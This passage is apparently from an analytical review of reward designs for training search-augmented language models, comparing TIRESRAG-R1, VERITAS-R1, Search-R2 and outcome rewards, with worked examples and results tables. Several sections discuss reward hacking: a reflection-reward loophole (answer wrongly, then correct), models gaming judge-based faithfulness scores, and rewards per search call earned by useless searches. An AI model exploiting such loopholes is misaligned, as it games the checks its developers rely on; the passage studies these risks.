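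So search models can learn the task about as well without separate written reasoning. *SSRL* (2025), which had models search their own knowledge, also found that longer thinking didn't reliably help, and suggested that such tasks depend more on knowledge than on thinking. But Xu and colleagues' prompt didn't remove all written reasoning, because queries can record intermediate conclusions. A model that searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" has already written down who the singer is. The model told to reason also tended to add more and more think tags until training collapsed, which may have lowered its accuracy. And a model that can do the task without written reasoning may still rely on any reasoning it does write.

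A fairly simple direct test would be to keep the question, queries and passages fixed, replace the last block of reasoning with one that reaches a different conclusion, and see which answer the model gives. Repeating the test with neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the change came from disturbing the format.

### Reading the reasoning to check the answer

Until someone runs such a test, agreement between a search model's reasoning and its answer is weak evidence about where the answer came from. An answer can pass Zhou and colleagues' Think-Answer check because the model derived it from the reasoning, because both came from the same passage, or because the model generated reasoning to fit an answer it was already likely to give. Failing the check is more informative if the reasoning reached a clear conclusion, because it shows that the answer didn't follow that conclusion.

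A reader can still treat the reasoning as an argument and check it against the sources. If it cites a passage for Spears's birthplace being McComb, Mississippi, and the passage does give that birthplace, the passage supports the answer however the model arrived at it. But the reader can't infer that the model would have answered differently if the passage had given another town.

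## Whether rewards for intermediate steps remove the failures

If the three failures occur because outcome rewards ignore intermediate steps, rewarding those steps should make the failures rarer. Huang and colleagues made missing evidence rarer by rewarding useful queries, though most of the problem remained. TIRESRAG-R1, a method by He and colleagues, who named the three failures, was an attempt to correct all of them at once.

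### The rewards in TIRESRAG-R1

A model trained with TIRESRAG-R1 searches and reasons much as Search-R1 does, but after answering, it can go back over its reasoning once, search again and give a second answer. Only the last answer counts. He et al. added this review step to catch wrong answers that follow sound reasoning.

The reward has four parts:

- **Answer:** the F1 score of the final answer.
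- **Sufficiency:** 1 if the question, reasoning and retrieved passages together support the reference answer, and 0 if they don't.
- **Thinking:** a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning.
- **Reflection:** 1 if the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one, −1 if it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, assigns the sufficiency and thinking scores. It is given the reference answer when it scores sufficiency. The prompt for the thinking score includes four criteria (sound logic, correct use of the evidence, no unsupported assumptions, and concision) and an instruction to ignore whether the final answer is right.

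The total reward at training step $t$ is

$$R = R_A + a_t\,(0.6\,R_T + 0.3\,R_S + 0.3\,R_R), \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\frac{t-0.9T}{10}\right)}$$

where $R_A$, $R_T$, $R_S$ and $R_R$ are the answer, thinking, sufficiency and reflection rewards, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The factor $a_t$ reduces the three extra rewards late in training, so that the model doesn't pursue them at the expense of accuracy. In a run of 150 steps, it stays above 0.97 for the first 100, falls to 0.5 at step 135 and ends at 0.18. (The paper's pseudocode has $t$ and $T$ the other way round, which would keep the extra rewards near zero for most of the run. The paper's description of the schedule matches the formula above, so the pseudocode is probably a misprint.)

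The reflection reward has a loophole, because a model that could answer correctly the first time would earn 0.3 more by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. He and colleagues don't report any case of this. They say few training examples called for reflection, so the model may have had little opportunity to learn to do it.

### The five attempts at the perfume question, scored again

To see what these rewards change, suppose the judge gives the five invented attempts at the perfume question thinking scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose also that the extra rewards have their full weight and no attempt revises its answer.

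| Attempt | Evidence sufficient? | Thinking score | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with exact match only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds both facts, answers correctly | Yes | 0.9 | 1.84 | +1.60 | +1.22 |
| B: finds nothing, guesses correctly | No | 0.2 | 1.12 | +0.46 | +1.22 |
| C: finds only the singer, answers wrongly | No | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.82 |
| D: finds nothing, answers wrongly | No | 0.1 | 0.06 | −1.23 | −0.82 |
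| E: finds both facts, then writes the wrong answer | Yes | 0.9 | 0.84 | +0.01 | −0.82 |

Training now favours the sound attempt over the lucky guess, but it still reinforces the guess. It also no longer discourages the good queries and reasoning in attempt E. But because all the words in an attempt still share one advantage, training no longer discourages E's wrong last line either, and it can't reward the reasoning while penalising the answer.

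Attempt C gets no sufficiency reward, even though its first search was useful, because that reward requires finding both facts and C found only one. The rewards for C and D differ only in the thinking score.

The benefits also fade as $a_t$ falls. At the last step of a 150-step run, the advantages would be +1.35, +1.08, −0.85, −0.93 and −0.65. Training would again reinforce the guess almost as strongly as the sound attempt and discourage the reasoning in E.

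### Three adjustments to the advantages

He and colleagues were concerned that an attempt could score well on reasoning and badly on its answer, so they added a consistency penalty. It uses three separate advantages for each attempt, $A^S$, $A^T$ and $A^A$, calculated within the group from the sufficiency, thinking and answer rewards. When their product is negative, the method lowers the attempt's overall advantage by

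$$0.1\,\bigl|A^S A^T A^A\bigr|$$

This is presumably the intended formula. The paper prints $A^T$ twice and omits $A^S$. The printed version would turn the penalty into a bonus in some cases where the answer is right.

A product of three numbers is negative when one or all three are negative, so the penalty applies in four of the eight possible cases. Here, "+" means above the group's average and "−" means below it.

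| Evidence | Reasoning | Answer | Penalty? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | No | Attempt A |
| + | + | − | Yes | Attempt E |
| + | − | + | Yes | Right answer after bad reasoning from good evidence |
| + | − | − | No | Faulty reasoning |
| − | + | + | Yes | Well-reasoned right answer with evidence missing |
| − | + | − | No | Careful reasoning that never found the evidence |
| − | − | + | No | Attempt B |
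| − | − | − | Yes | Attempt D |

The penalty correctly lowers E's advantage from +0.01 to −0.10 for its mismatch. It doesn't apply to the lucky guess, because two minus signs cancel. It also wrongly applies to D, which is consistent because its evidence, reasoning and answer are all bad. A rule that compared the answer with the reasoning directly would avoid both mistakes.

The second adjustment gives harder questions more weight. GRPO's normalisation hides how well a group did overall: rewards of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. To correct for this, He and colleagues multiply every advantage by a weight that depends on the share $s$ of the group's attempts with sufficient evidence:

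$$W(s) = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1+\exp\bigl(10\,(s-0.75)\bigr)}$$

The weight is 0.48 if every attempt found sufficient evidence and 1.5 if none did, so the hardest questions count about three times as much as the easiest. Unfortunately, when no attempt in a group found the evidence, any right answer must be a guess or come from memory, and the method gives these answers the largest weight.

Finally, a filter removes questions on which the attempts were all right or all wrong. (The pseudocode seems to keep a group only if every answer reward is between 0.1 and 0.9, which would also remove the perfume question, but the description in the text is more plausible.) The filter removes some of the groups where the extra rewards could help training most. If four attempts were like A and one was like B, the guess would have an advantage of −2.0, whereas an outcome reward would give all five the same advantage.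 But the filter removes this group because all five answers are right. It also removes groups of five wrong attempts in which only some found the evidence.

### Accuracy compared with plain GRPO

He and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with the full method and compared it with the same model trained with plain GRPO. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Questions | Plain GRPO | TIRESRAG-R1 | Gain |
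|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.4 | 41.0 | 4.6 |
| 2Wiki | 46.4 | 52.8 | 6.4 |
| MuSiQue | 16.2 | 19.4 | 3.2 |
| Bamboogle | 36.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |

The first three sets have 500 questions each and Bamboogle has 125, so the new model answered about 81 more questions correctly out of 1,625. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But the paper gives only one result per method, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

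Plain GRPO is also a weak baseline, because its answer reward collapsed partway through training. Search-R1, retrained on the same questions with F1 as its only reward, was steadier and averaged 35.4 over the four sets, compared with 33.8 for plain GRPO and 39.3 for TIRESRAG-R1. TIRESRAG-R1's average gain is 4.0 points over Search-R1, compared with 5.6 over plain GRPO.

The average improvement of 5.8% given in the paper's introduction matches the gain in exact match over LeTS, a different method that already rewards intermediate steps. He and colleagues copied the LeTS scores from the LeTS paper instead of retraining the method. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the lead over LeTS was 13.9 points on 2Wiki but less than two points on each of the other datasets.

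The gain also depends on the training algorithm. He and colleagues tried the same rewards with Reinforce++, which compares each attempt with the whole batch instead of with other attempts at the same question. The instruction-tuned model then averaged 34.7, about one point above plain GRPO. The base model averaged 36.9 under Reinforce++ and 37.5 under GRPO. Neither comparison includes a Reinforce++ model trained only on outcomes, so they don't show how much the extra rewards contributed under Reinforce++.

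Some of the margin may come from tuning. The paper compares settings by their scores on the same four sets it uses for its main results, which tends to inflate the scores of the chosen combination. Settings unrelated to the reward also have a large effect on scores. The model's average exact match fell by 3.6 points when it was given seven passages per search instead of five, and by about four points when it was given three.

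### Which parts produced the gain

He and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. The last column averages the four sets equally.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.0 | 52.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 | 39.3 |
| No difficulty weight | 38.2 | 49.2 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
| No consistency penalty | 38.0 | 44.2 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 34.3 |
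| No thinking reward | 39.8 | 44.8 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 36.4 | 46.4 | 16.2 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| No reflection reward | 37.8 | 44.6 | 10.8 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| No sufficiency reward | 37.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| No filtering | 18.8 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 16.4 |

Removing any one part of the method loses most or all of its improvement, and He and colleagues conclude that every part is necessary. But the losses are strangely large. Leaving aside the filter, the losses from removing each of the five other parts add up to about 30 points, while the whole method gains only 5.6 over plain GRPO. The parts may depend heavily on one another, or the full method may have had a lucky run or better-tuned settings than the reduced versions.

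The reflection result is especially hard to explain. He and colleagues say that the reflection signal was sparse, yet without the reflection reward the MuSiQue score fell from 19.4 to 10.8, well below plain GRPO. I would want to see that run repeated before concluding that rewarding reflection nearly doubles accuracy on MuSiQue.

The sufficiency reward contributes the most to the average score of the three extra rewards, but only by a small margin. This fits the earlier finding that insufficient retrieval is the most common failure. He and colleagues suggest that, without this reward, the model may have exploited the other rewards and neglected the documents. This is possible, because a model can write well-structured reasoning without finding anything, but they don't show trajectories from that run.

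Filtering has a far larger effect than anything else in the table, so the rewards' own contribution is unclear. Plain GRPO had neither the extra rewards nor the filter, and nobody ran it with the filter alone. Such a run might have avoided the collapse and closed part of the gap. This comparison is important because Jin, Yoon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a retrieval reward.

The extra rewards may have made filtering necessary. He and colleagues blame the late collapse on uniform groups, which they say produce zero advantages and noisy updates. That is true of an outcome reward, but with the extra rewards, the advantages in such groups usually aren't zero. Suppose five attempts all find nothing and answer wrongly, and the judge gives four of them a thinking score of 0.2 and the other 0.1. The rewards are 0.12 and 0.06. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages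 of +0.5 and −2.0, which the difficulty weight scales to about +0.75 and −3.0, so a small difference in the judge's score produces a large update. This would explain why, without filtering, the full method scored less than half as much as plain GRPO, although He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The judge's quality also affected the results. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as judge, TIRESRAG-R1 scored 39.4 on HotpotQA and 41.6 on Bamboogle, keeping much of its gain on both. On MuSiQue it scored 16.6, hardly better than plain GRPO's 16.2.

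### Whether the three failures became rarer

The August 2025 revision of the paper does not report how often the three failures occur after training with the new rewards. It does show that TIRESRAG-R1 can avoid each failure, with one case study per failure in which plain GRPO was wrong and TIRESRAG-R1 was right. In one, TIRESRAG-R1 states that Nolan was born before Anguiano and then answers "Dennis E. Nolan".

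The accuracy scores suggest that the new rewards reduced retrieval failures, faulty reasoning or both, though this inference is rough. On 2Wiki, the new model got 32 more questions right than plain GRPO, while He and colleagues' original labels imply only about 14 answer-reasoning mismatches on that set. If the plain GRPO model in this comparison failed in about the same way as the one they diagnosed, fixing every mismatch would account for less than half of the gain.

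Most of the errors remained, however. The number of answers that failed exact match fell by 12% on 2Wiki, 7% on HotpotQA and 4% on MuSiQue. Even when graded by GPT-4o, which allows for differences in wording, the new model was wrong on 38.6% of 2Wiki questions and 72.6% of MuSiQue questions.

The model trained with the sufficiency reward searched less than the one trained with plain GRPO, averaging 2.35 searches instead of 2.9 overall and 2.6 instead of 3.9 on MuSiQue. Its written reasoning was also about 15% shorter. Since accuracy rose at the same time, the model probably wasted fewer searches. The paper doesn't report how often the new model's evidence was sufficient on the test questions, so it doesn't show directly whether insufficient retrieval became rarer.

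When He and colleagues left out the thinking reward, the judge's thinking scores fluctuated and declined during training, while the answer reward stayed close to that of the full method. So a model can keep getting answers right while its reasoning, as scored by the judge, gets worse. But the full method trains the model to raise scores from the same judge, Qwen3-8B. The full method's higher thinking scores could reflect better reasoning or just a style that Qwen3-8B scores highly.

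### VERITAS-R1

Zhou and colleagues used much smaller extra rewards. They turned two of their faithfulness checks into training signals for a seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 and called the result VERITAS-R1. The reward is

$$R = R_{EM} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

The rewards for intermediate steps leave out the Think-Search check because existing models already did well on it. The Think-Answer reward uses the string check, which tests whether the final answer appears in the last block of reasoning.

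Running Claude on every training attempt would have been slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a cheaper substitute, which is the imitation model from their evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples from Search-R1 trajectories for Information-Think, and they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of them. On the other 3,000, the smaller model's labels matched Claude's 89.9% of the time.

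The timing is the reverse of TIRESRAG-R1's. Zhou and colleagues trained on exact match alone for the first pass through the data, raised the faithfulness rewards gradually over the next half pass, and then kept them at full strength. They thought introducing these rewards too early would stop the model from exploring different ways of reasoning.

The table gives averages over seven question sets, using Zhou and colleagues' own runs of the published baseline.

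| Training reward | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With Information-Think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With Think-Answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

Zhou and colleagues report that using both rewards improved Information-Think by about 14% and Think-Answer by 7.7%. These are relative gains, equal to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The gain looks repeatable with only the Information-Think reward, since three further training runs averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, all above the baseline.

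#### The judge that graded its own student

The same imitation model supplied the Information-Think reward and scored the trained models on Information-Think. Likewise, one string check produced both the Think-Answer reward and the Think-Answer score. A model can raise such scores by learning the scorer's quirks, without becoming more faithful. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided this circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that applies to their diagnosis of existing search models, not to the scores of VERITAS-R1.

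The best evidence against this explanation is that each reward also improved the other score. Rewarding only Information-Think raised Think-Answer from 0.808 to 0.869, and rewarding only Think-Answer raised Information-Think from 0.608 to 0.652. The model rewarded only for Information-Think had no direct incentive to pass the string check. It may have written more about its passages, though, and a longer discussion that mentions more names is more likely to contain the answer.

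As in the Anguiano case, the string check would pass attempt E if its last block of reasoning mentioned Britney Spears, so the higher score is poor evidence that answers matched their reasoning more often.

Zhou and colleagues' results for individual question sets only weakly support their conclusion that better faithfulness leads to higher accuracy. With the Information-Think reward alone, faithfulness rose most on Natural Questions, from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2Wiki, faithfulness hardly changed (0.349 to 0.354), but exact match had its largest gain (0.381 to 0.423). The format-trained Search-R1 reached an exact match of 0.413 on 2Wiki with an Information-Think score of 0.190. So the extra reward may have improved accuracy for some other reason, such as making training steadier or giving the model a signal when all its answers were equally right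 or wrong.

### How intermediate rewards can go wrong

An outcome reward is hard to game because the model has to produce the right words. When a wrong answer can also earn reward, earning that reward may be easier than answering correctly. Zhou and colleagues think this happened when they applied the Information-Think reward from the start of training. The average Information-Think score rose to 0.766, compared with 0.697 under the gradual schedule, but exact match was lower, at 0.433 compared with 0.447.

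They call this reward hacking, but the evidence is ambiguous. Average accuracy was 0.433, slightly above Search-R1's 0.431. Accuracy fell on MuSiQue (0.201 to 0.174) and Bamboogle, but rose on 2Wiki (0.381 to 0.429) and PopQA, a set of simple questions about entities (0.450 to 0.480). The model could have learned to exploit flaws in the judge, or it could have become more attentive to its passages in a way that didn't help it answer. Having Claude or a person score the same trajectories would help settle this.

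Large weights on intermediate rewards increase the incentive to game them. Zhou and colleagues found that performance declined when they raised either faithfulness weight above 0.05. In TIRESRAG-R1, by contrast, a completely wrong answer can earn up to 0.9 before any credit for reflection, nearly as much as a correct answer earns on its own. Partial credit for matching words can raise the total further. If attempt E had ended with "Jackson, Mississippi", its F1 score of 0.5 would have brought its total to 1.34, more than the correct guess in B earned.

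#### Rewards for search calls and rewards for right answers

The simplest intermediate reward is one for each search call, as in UR2, another method for training search models. It needs no judge and encourages a model to search when it would otherwise answer from memory. Song and colleagues used a similar reward, for searching at least once, at the start of R1-Searcher's training and then removed it. But a reward per call doesn't depend on what the search found. If each call earned 0.1 and a correct answer earned 1, a model that ran twelve useless searches and answered wrongly would earn 1.2, as much as one that ran two good searches and answered correctly. Limiting the number of searches would reduce this problem but not remove it.

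He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, close off this strategy by giving the extra reward only when the answer is right:

$$R = r_{\text{outcome}}\,(1 + r_{\text{process}})$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{process}}$ is the share of retrieved passages that an outside judge considers useful. A wrong answer always gets a reward of 0, however useful the retrieved passages were.

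The next table applies each kind of reward to attempts A to E. It uses GRPO throughout so that the rewards can be compared, although VERITAS-R1 used PPO. The reward per call is calculated with two searches in every attempt except B. Attempts A, C and E pass both of VERITAS-R1's checks, and B and D pass neither. For Search-R2's reward, a third of the passages in A are useful, and B retrieves nothing useful.

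| Reward | A: sound | B: guess | C: half the evidence | D: nothing | E: slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | +1.22 | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 per search call | +1.44 | +0.99 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| VERITAS-R1 | +1.29 | +1.15 | −0.77 | −0.91 | −0.77 |
| Search-R2 | +1.49 | +0.92 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| TIRESRAG-R1, before its adjustments | +1.60 | +0.46 | −0.85 | −1.23 | +0.01 |

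All of these rewards still reinforce the lucky guess in this group. Search-R2's reward is the hardest to game, but it gives no credit to good searches that end in a wrong answer, so C and E get no more reward than D. If all five answers are wrong, every reward is zero and the model gets no signal, as with exact match.

Search-R2's reward also measures how much of the retrieved text was useful, not whether the evidence was complete. Suppose a model makes one search for the singer, gets one useful passage out of three, and then guesses McComb correctly, earning 1.33. A model that also looks up the birthplace, and again gets one useful passage out of three, earns 1.33 too, so the reward does not penalize insufficient retrieval in this case. An extra search to check the answer would lower the score if it returned nothing new.

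Search-R2 can also repair failed attempts. After the model finishes an attempt, the same model checks whether the reasoning is coherent. If it isn't, the model picks the step where the reasoning first went wrong, deletes everything after that point and continues from there. In one example, a search model without this repair step follows a passage about the wrong person, Aguinaldo, and never corrects the mistake. Search-R2 cuts the attempt at that point and goes on to the right person, Quezon. Training rewards the whole attempt, including the decisions about whether and where to cut.

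He, Hu and colleagues show that the average improvement from these repairs is

$$\Delta J = \mathcal{A} + \mathcal{V}\,\mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the model chooses which attempts to keep, $\mathcal{V}$ is the share it tries to repair, and $\mathcal{S}$ measures how well it chooses where to cut. Cutting at a point chosen without looking at the attempt gives $\mathcal{S} = 0$, because rewriting the ending then just produces another ordinary attempt. The paper claims that the improvement is positive only if $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are both positive, but by its own formula a large enough value of one could outweigh a small negative value of the other.

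He, Hu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier search models on seven question sets, with models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. This is encouraging because TIRESRAG-R1's results cover only three-billion-parameter models. But comparing the complete system with Search-R1 doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the repairs. Repairs can turn a failed attempt into a correct one, which gives GRPO something to learn from even with a plain outcome reward, much as REX-RAG's hints do.

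## Whether larger models, better search and steadier training remove the failures

If an outcome reward is good enough, a better model, search engine or training procedure should remove the failures without any change to the reward. Jin, Yoon and colleagues ran the broadest test of this in May 2025. They kept Search-R1's basic setup and varied the reward, starting model and search engine in separate experiments. They measured exact match on seven question sets, which counts wrong answers but doesn't identify which of the three failures caused them.

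### Extra rewards for format and retrieval

Their format reward gives a wrong answer partial credit if the attempt uses the tags correctly, and takes the same amount off a right answer if the attempt doesn't. The amount was 0.4 for seven-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The table gives average exact match without and with this reward. "Instruct" models have been tuned to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

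| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

The format reward improved performance in eight of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues say it does so consistently. It helped base models in five of six comparisons and instruct models in three of six. This fits their explanation that base models have trouble producing the tags that trigger a search.

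The largest gain was for the 3B base model under PPO, and nearly all of it came from multi-hop questions. The model's average score rose from 0.174 to 0.308 on the four multi-hop sets, but only from 0.476 to 0.498 on the three simpler ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, report that this base model tends to search only once. The format reward may have ended that habit. If so, a reward that carries no information about evidence removed a good deal of insufficient retrieval. This is a guess, because the results table doesn't include the number of searches.

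The retrieval reward added 0.1 when the answer was wrong but the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. Under PPO, adding it to the format reward lowered average exact match from 0.389 to 0.340 for the 3B base model and from 0.434 to 0.419 for the 7B base model. Under GRPO, the 3B model's average rose from 0.382 to 0.385, while the 7B model's fell from 0.420 to 0.410. Larger retrieval rewards reduced performance further. Jin and colleagues conclude that retrieval rewards are unnecessary.

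The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because this bonus does little of what critics of outcome rewards want. With the 7B settings, and assuming correct format, the five invented attempts at the perfume question would earn 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, giving advantages of +1.21, +1.21, −0.93, −0.93 and −0.57. The lucky guess in B still earns as much as the sound work in A. Attempt C gets nothing for finding the singer, because none of its passages mentions McComb. Only E benefits, so the main effect is to soften the penalty for finding the evidence and then failing to use it.

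Huang and colleagues found that a similar bonus helped a little when correct answers could also earn it, and helped more when the credit went only to the query that found the evidence. A retrieval reward's usefulness therefore seems to depend heavily on which action receives it.

### The starting model

A model that is better at reasoning isn't necessarily a better starting point for learning to search. Jin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Under PPO, the distilled model scored 0.344 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.434. Under GRPO, the distilled model's training collapsed and it scored 0.100, lower than Qwen2.5-7B scores without search. Early in training, the distilled model rarely managed to call the search engine, so it had few successful searches to learn from. At 14 billion parameters, the gap under PPO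 shrank to less than 0.03.

Increasing model size helped more reliably. With GRPO and the format reward, the 3B, 7B and 14B base models averaged 0.382, 0.420 and 0.491. On MuSiQue they scored 0.148, 0.180 and 0.261. Jin and colleagues also trained a 32B model and report diminishing returns on Bamboogle. Bamboogle scores rose steadily up to 14B (0.307, 0.411 and 0.516), so the slowdown presumably comes after that. The 14B model still failed exact match on 74% of MuSiQue questions and 51% of 2Wiki questions, although some of those answers will have been correct but worded differently.

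More training questions made less difference. With PPO, a 3B model averaged 0.373 after training on 1,000 questions and 0.384 after training on 10,000.

Some results suggest that stronger models need less help from special rewards and methods. For base models trained with PPO, the format reward raised scores by 8.6 points at 3B and 0.3 at 7B, but lowered them by 2.0 at 14B. Zhang and colleagues found that R2-Searcher's lead over AutoRefine in both retrieval and reasoning success fell from about 8% with Qwen2.5-3B to about 3% with the newer Qwen3-4B. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because its lead in exact match on 2Wiki grew from 10% to 25%. R2-Searcher's own rates of retrieval and reasoning success both rose with the better model, which is more informative than a rise in accuracy alone.

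### The same model with better search

Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with four search engines of different quality. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and E5 compares the query with each passage by meaning. E5 can search the collection exactly, or approximately to save time. Recall here measures how well each engine retrieves the needed information.

| Engine in training and testing | Recall | Exact match |
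|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 |

The model that received random passages soon stopped searching, while the one with BM25 searched more and more to make up for poor results. Random passages make Liu and colleagues' grounding gap zero, so the model correctly learned from the outcome reward that searching was pointless. A model that answers from memory may therefore have learned to do so by training with a bad retriever.

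A trained model also improves with a better search engine. Jin and colleagues switched the model trained with exact E5 to Google Search, which changed both the ranking and the document collection.

| Questions | Exact E5 | Google Search | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.424 | 0.560 | 24% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.265 | 0.603 | 46% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.288 | 0.293 | 1% |

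Better search fixes many errors where the answer is a fact someone has written down, but almost none where the model has to work the answer out. The three sets together have only 512 questions, but the difference is large.

#### Larger agents and the correct documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on much larger models and much harder questions. They started from BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts that usually take many searches to find. For 830 of these questions, human annotators checked that a fixed set of documents supported every clue. The full collection has about 100,000 documents, most of them chosen as plausible distractions. The table shows the share of evidence documents each model found and the accuracy of its answers, first with BM25 and then with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a stronger retriever.

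| Model | Evidence found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 16.4% → 36.9% | 14.6% → 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% → 50.8% | 15.5% → 36.1% |
| o3 | 56.6% → 73.2% | 49.3% → 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% → 79.0% | 55.9% → 70.1% |

With the better retriever, every model in the table answered more questions correctly and used slightly fewer searches. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct documents directly, gpt-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 83.3%. This cut gpt-4.1's error rate from 64.6% to 6.5%, a reduction of about nine tenths, so most of its errors evidently came from not retrieving the evidence it needed.

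The retriever didn't cause all of those failures, since supplying the documents also spares the model from planning searches, writing queries and ignoring distractions. The setup caused some failures too, because models saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after that point in every document that contained it.

The models also differed in how well their stated confidence reflected weak evidence. Chen and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate with every answer. With BM25, gpt-4.1's estimates were off by 69 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5. A user of a model like gpt-4.1 would get little warning that an answer lacked enough evidence.

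The developers of these models, all since replaced by newer ones, haven't published full training recipes, so the models' results can't show that outcome rewards suffice. Chen and colleagues also tested the 32B version of Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues had trained with outcome and format rewards, and it scored 3.86% with BM25. It had been trained on Wikipedia questions that take a few searches, whereas GPT-5 averaged 23 searches per test question with the same retriever. A larger model evidently doesn't learn to run long searches by training on questions that need only a few.

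Models trained on longer searches or the live web can still answer without enough evidence. In Shao and colleagues' SeekBench results, ASearcher (built for long searches) and DeepResearcher (trained on web pages) answered without good evidence more often than Search-R1 did, partly because Search-R1 often didn't answer at all.

BrowseComp-Plus separates errors caused by missing evidence from other errors, but it doesn't divide the others into faulty reasoning and answer-reasoning mismatch. The count of all three failures by He and colleagues comes from one three-billion-parameter model answering Wikipedia questions. The experiments on crediting useful queries and on training collapse also used Wikipedia, with models of three to seven billion parameters. These small-model studies can't show whether mismatches remain as rare, or faulty reasoning as common, when a large agent searches the open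 web.

### Training collapse

Search models trained with GRPO often improve for a while and then collapse. Deng and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of 3B and 7B Qwen models, and the reward dropped to zero within 300 steps in all four. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* that once training collapses, the output first turns into a jumble of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition of a few tokens, often ones related to the think tag.

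The damage begins before it is visible in the reward curve. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability the model assigned to its own correct attempts, which training should raise. In one run, this probability stayed flat at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. They also found that, late in training, a single update lowered the probability of the correct attempts for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect ones.

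Their explanation is that right and wrong attempts resemble each other too closely. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a right attempt's search. Suppose attempts A, C and E at the perfume question all start with the same good query about the singer. Under an exact-match reward, their advantages are +1.22, −0.82 and −0.82, which add up to about −0.4, so the net update lowers the probability of a query that every sound attempt needs. As correct attempts become less probable, the model produces more low-probability text. Penalties on such text have larger effects, which makes the problem worse.

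Wu and colleagues also blame the penalties. For a 7B model, they found that 44% of penalised search steps retrieved only documents that correct attempts at the same question also retrieved. Human annotators judged 89 of 100 such steps helpful. Wu and colleagues argue that negative advantages outweigh positive ones for most of training, so the model learns what to avoid without enough guidance on what to write instead. Since the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, the imbalance presumably arises because wrong attempts are longer and contribute more tokens.

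If either account is right, collapse is partly a problem with outcome rewards. The good query gets penalised because one score covers the whole attempt. But a change to the training procedure can prevent the collapse even if the reward stays the same.

#### What the remedies show

Deng and colleagues add a loss term that penalizes any fall in the probability of attempts with zero or positive advantage. The term kept training stable at full strength, but at a twentieth of that strength it only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With this term, the 7B base model's average exact match was 0.480, compared with 0.350 for plain GRPO and 0.439 for Tree-GRPO, a method that scores intermediate steps by comparing attempts that branch from a shared beginning. They conclude that outcome rewards are sufficient once training is stable. However, they took the plain GRPO score from the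 Search-R1 paper instead of retraining the model, and they allowed three turns while Search-R1 allowed four.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by training them all on the same questions with the same retriever. The table gives each method's average F1 across seven question sets, using the 7B model. CalibAdv is their own method.

| Method | Average F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO (Search-R1) | 49.15 | Step 58 of 205 |
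| Deng and colleagues' added loss term | 54.70 | None |
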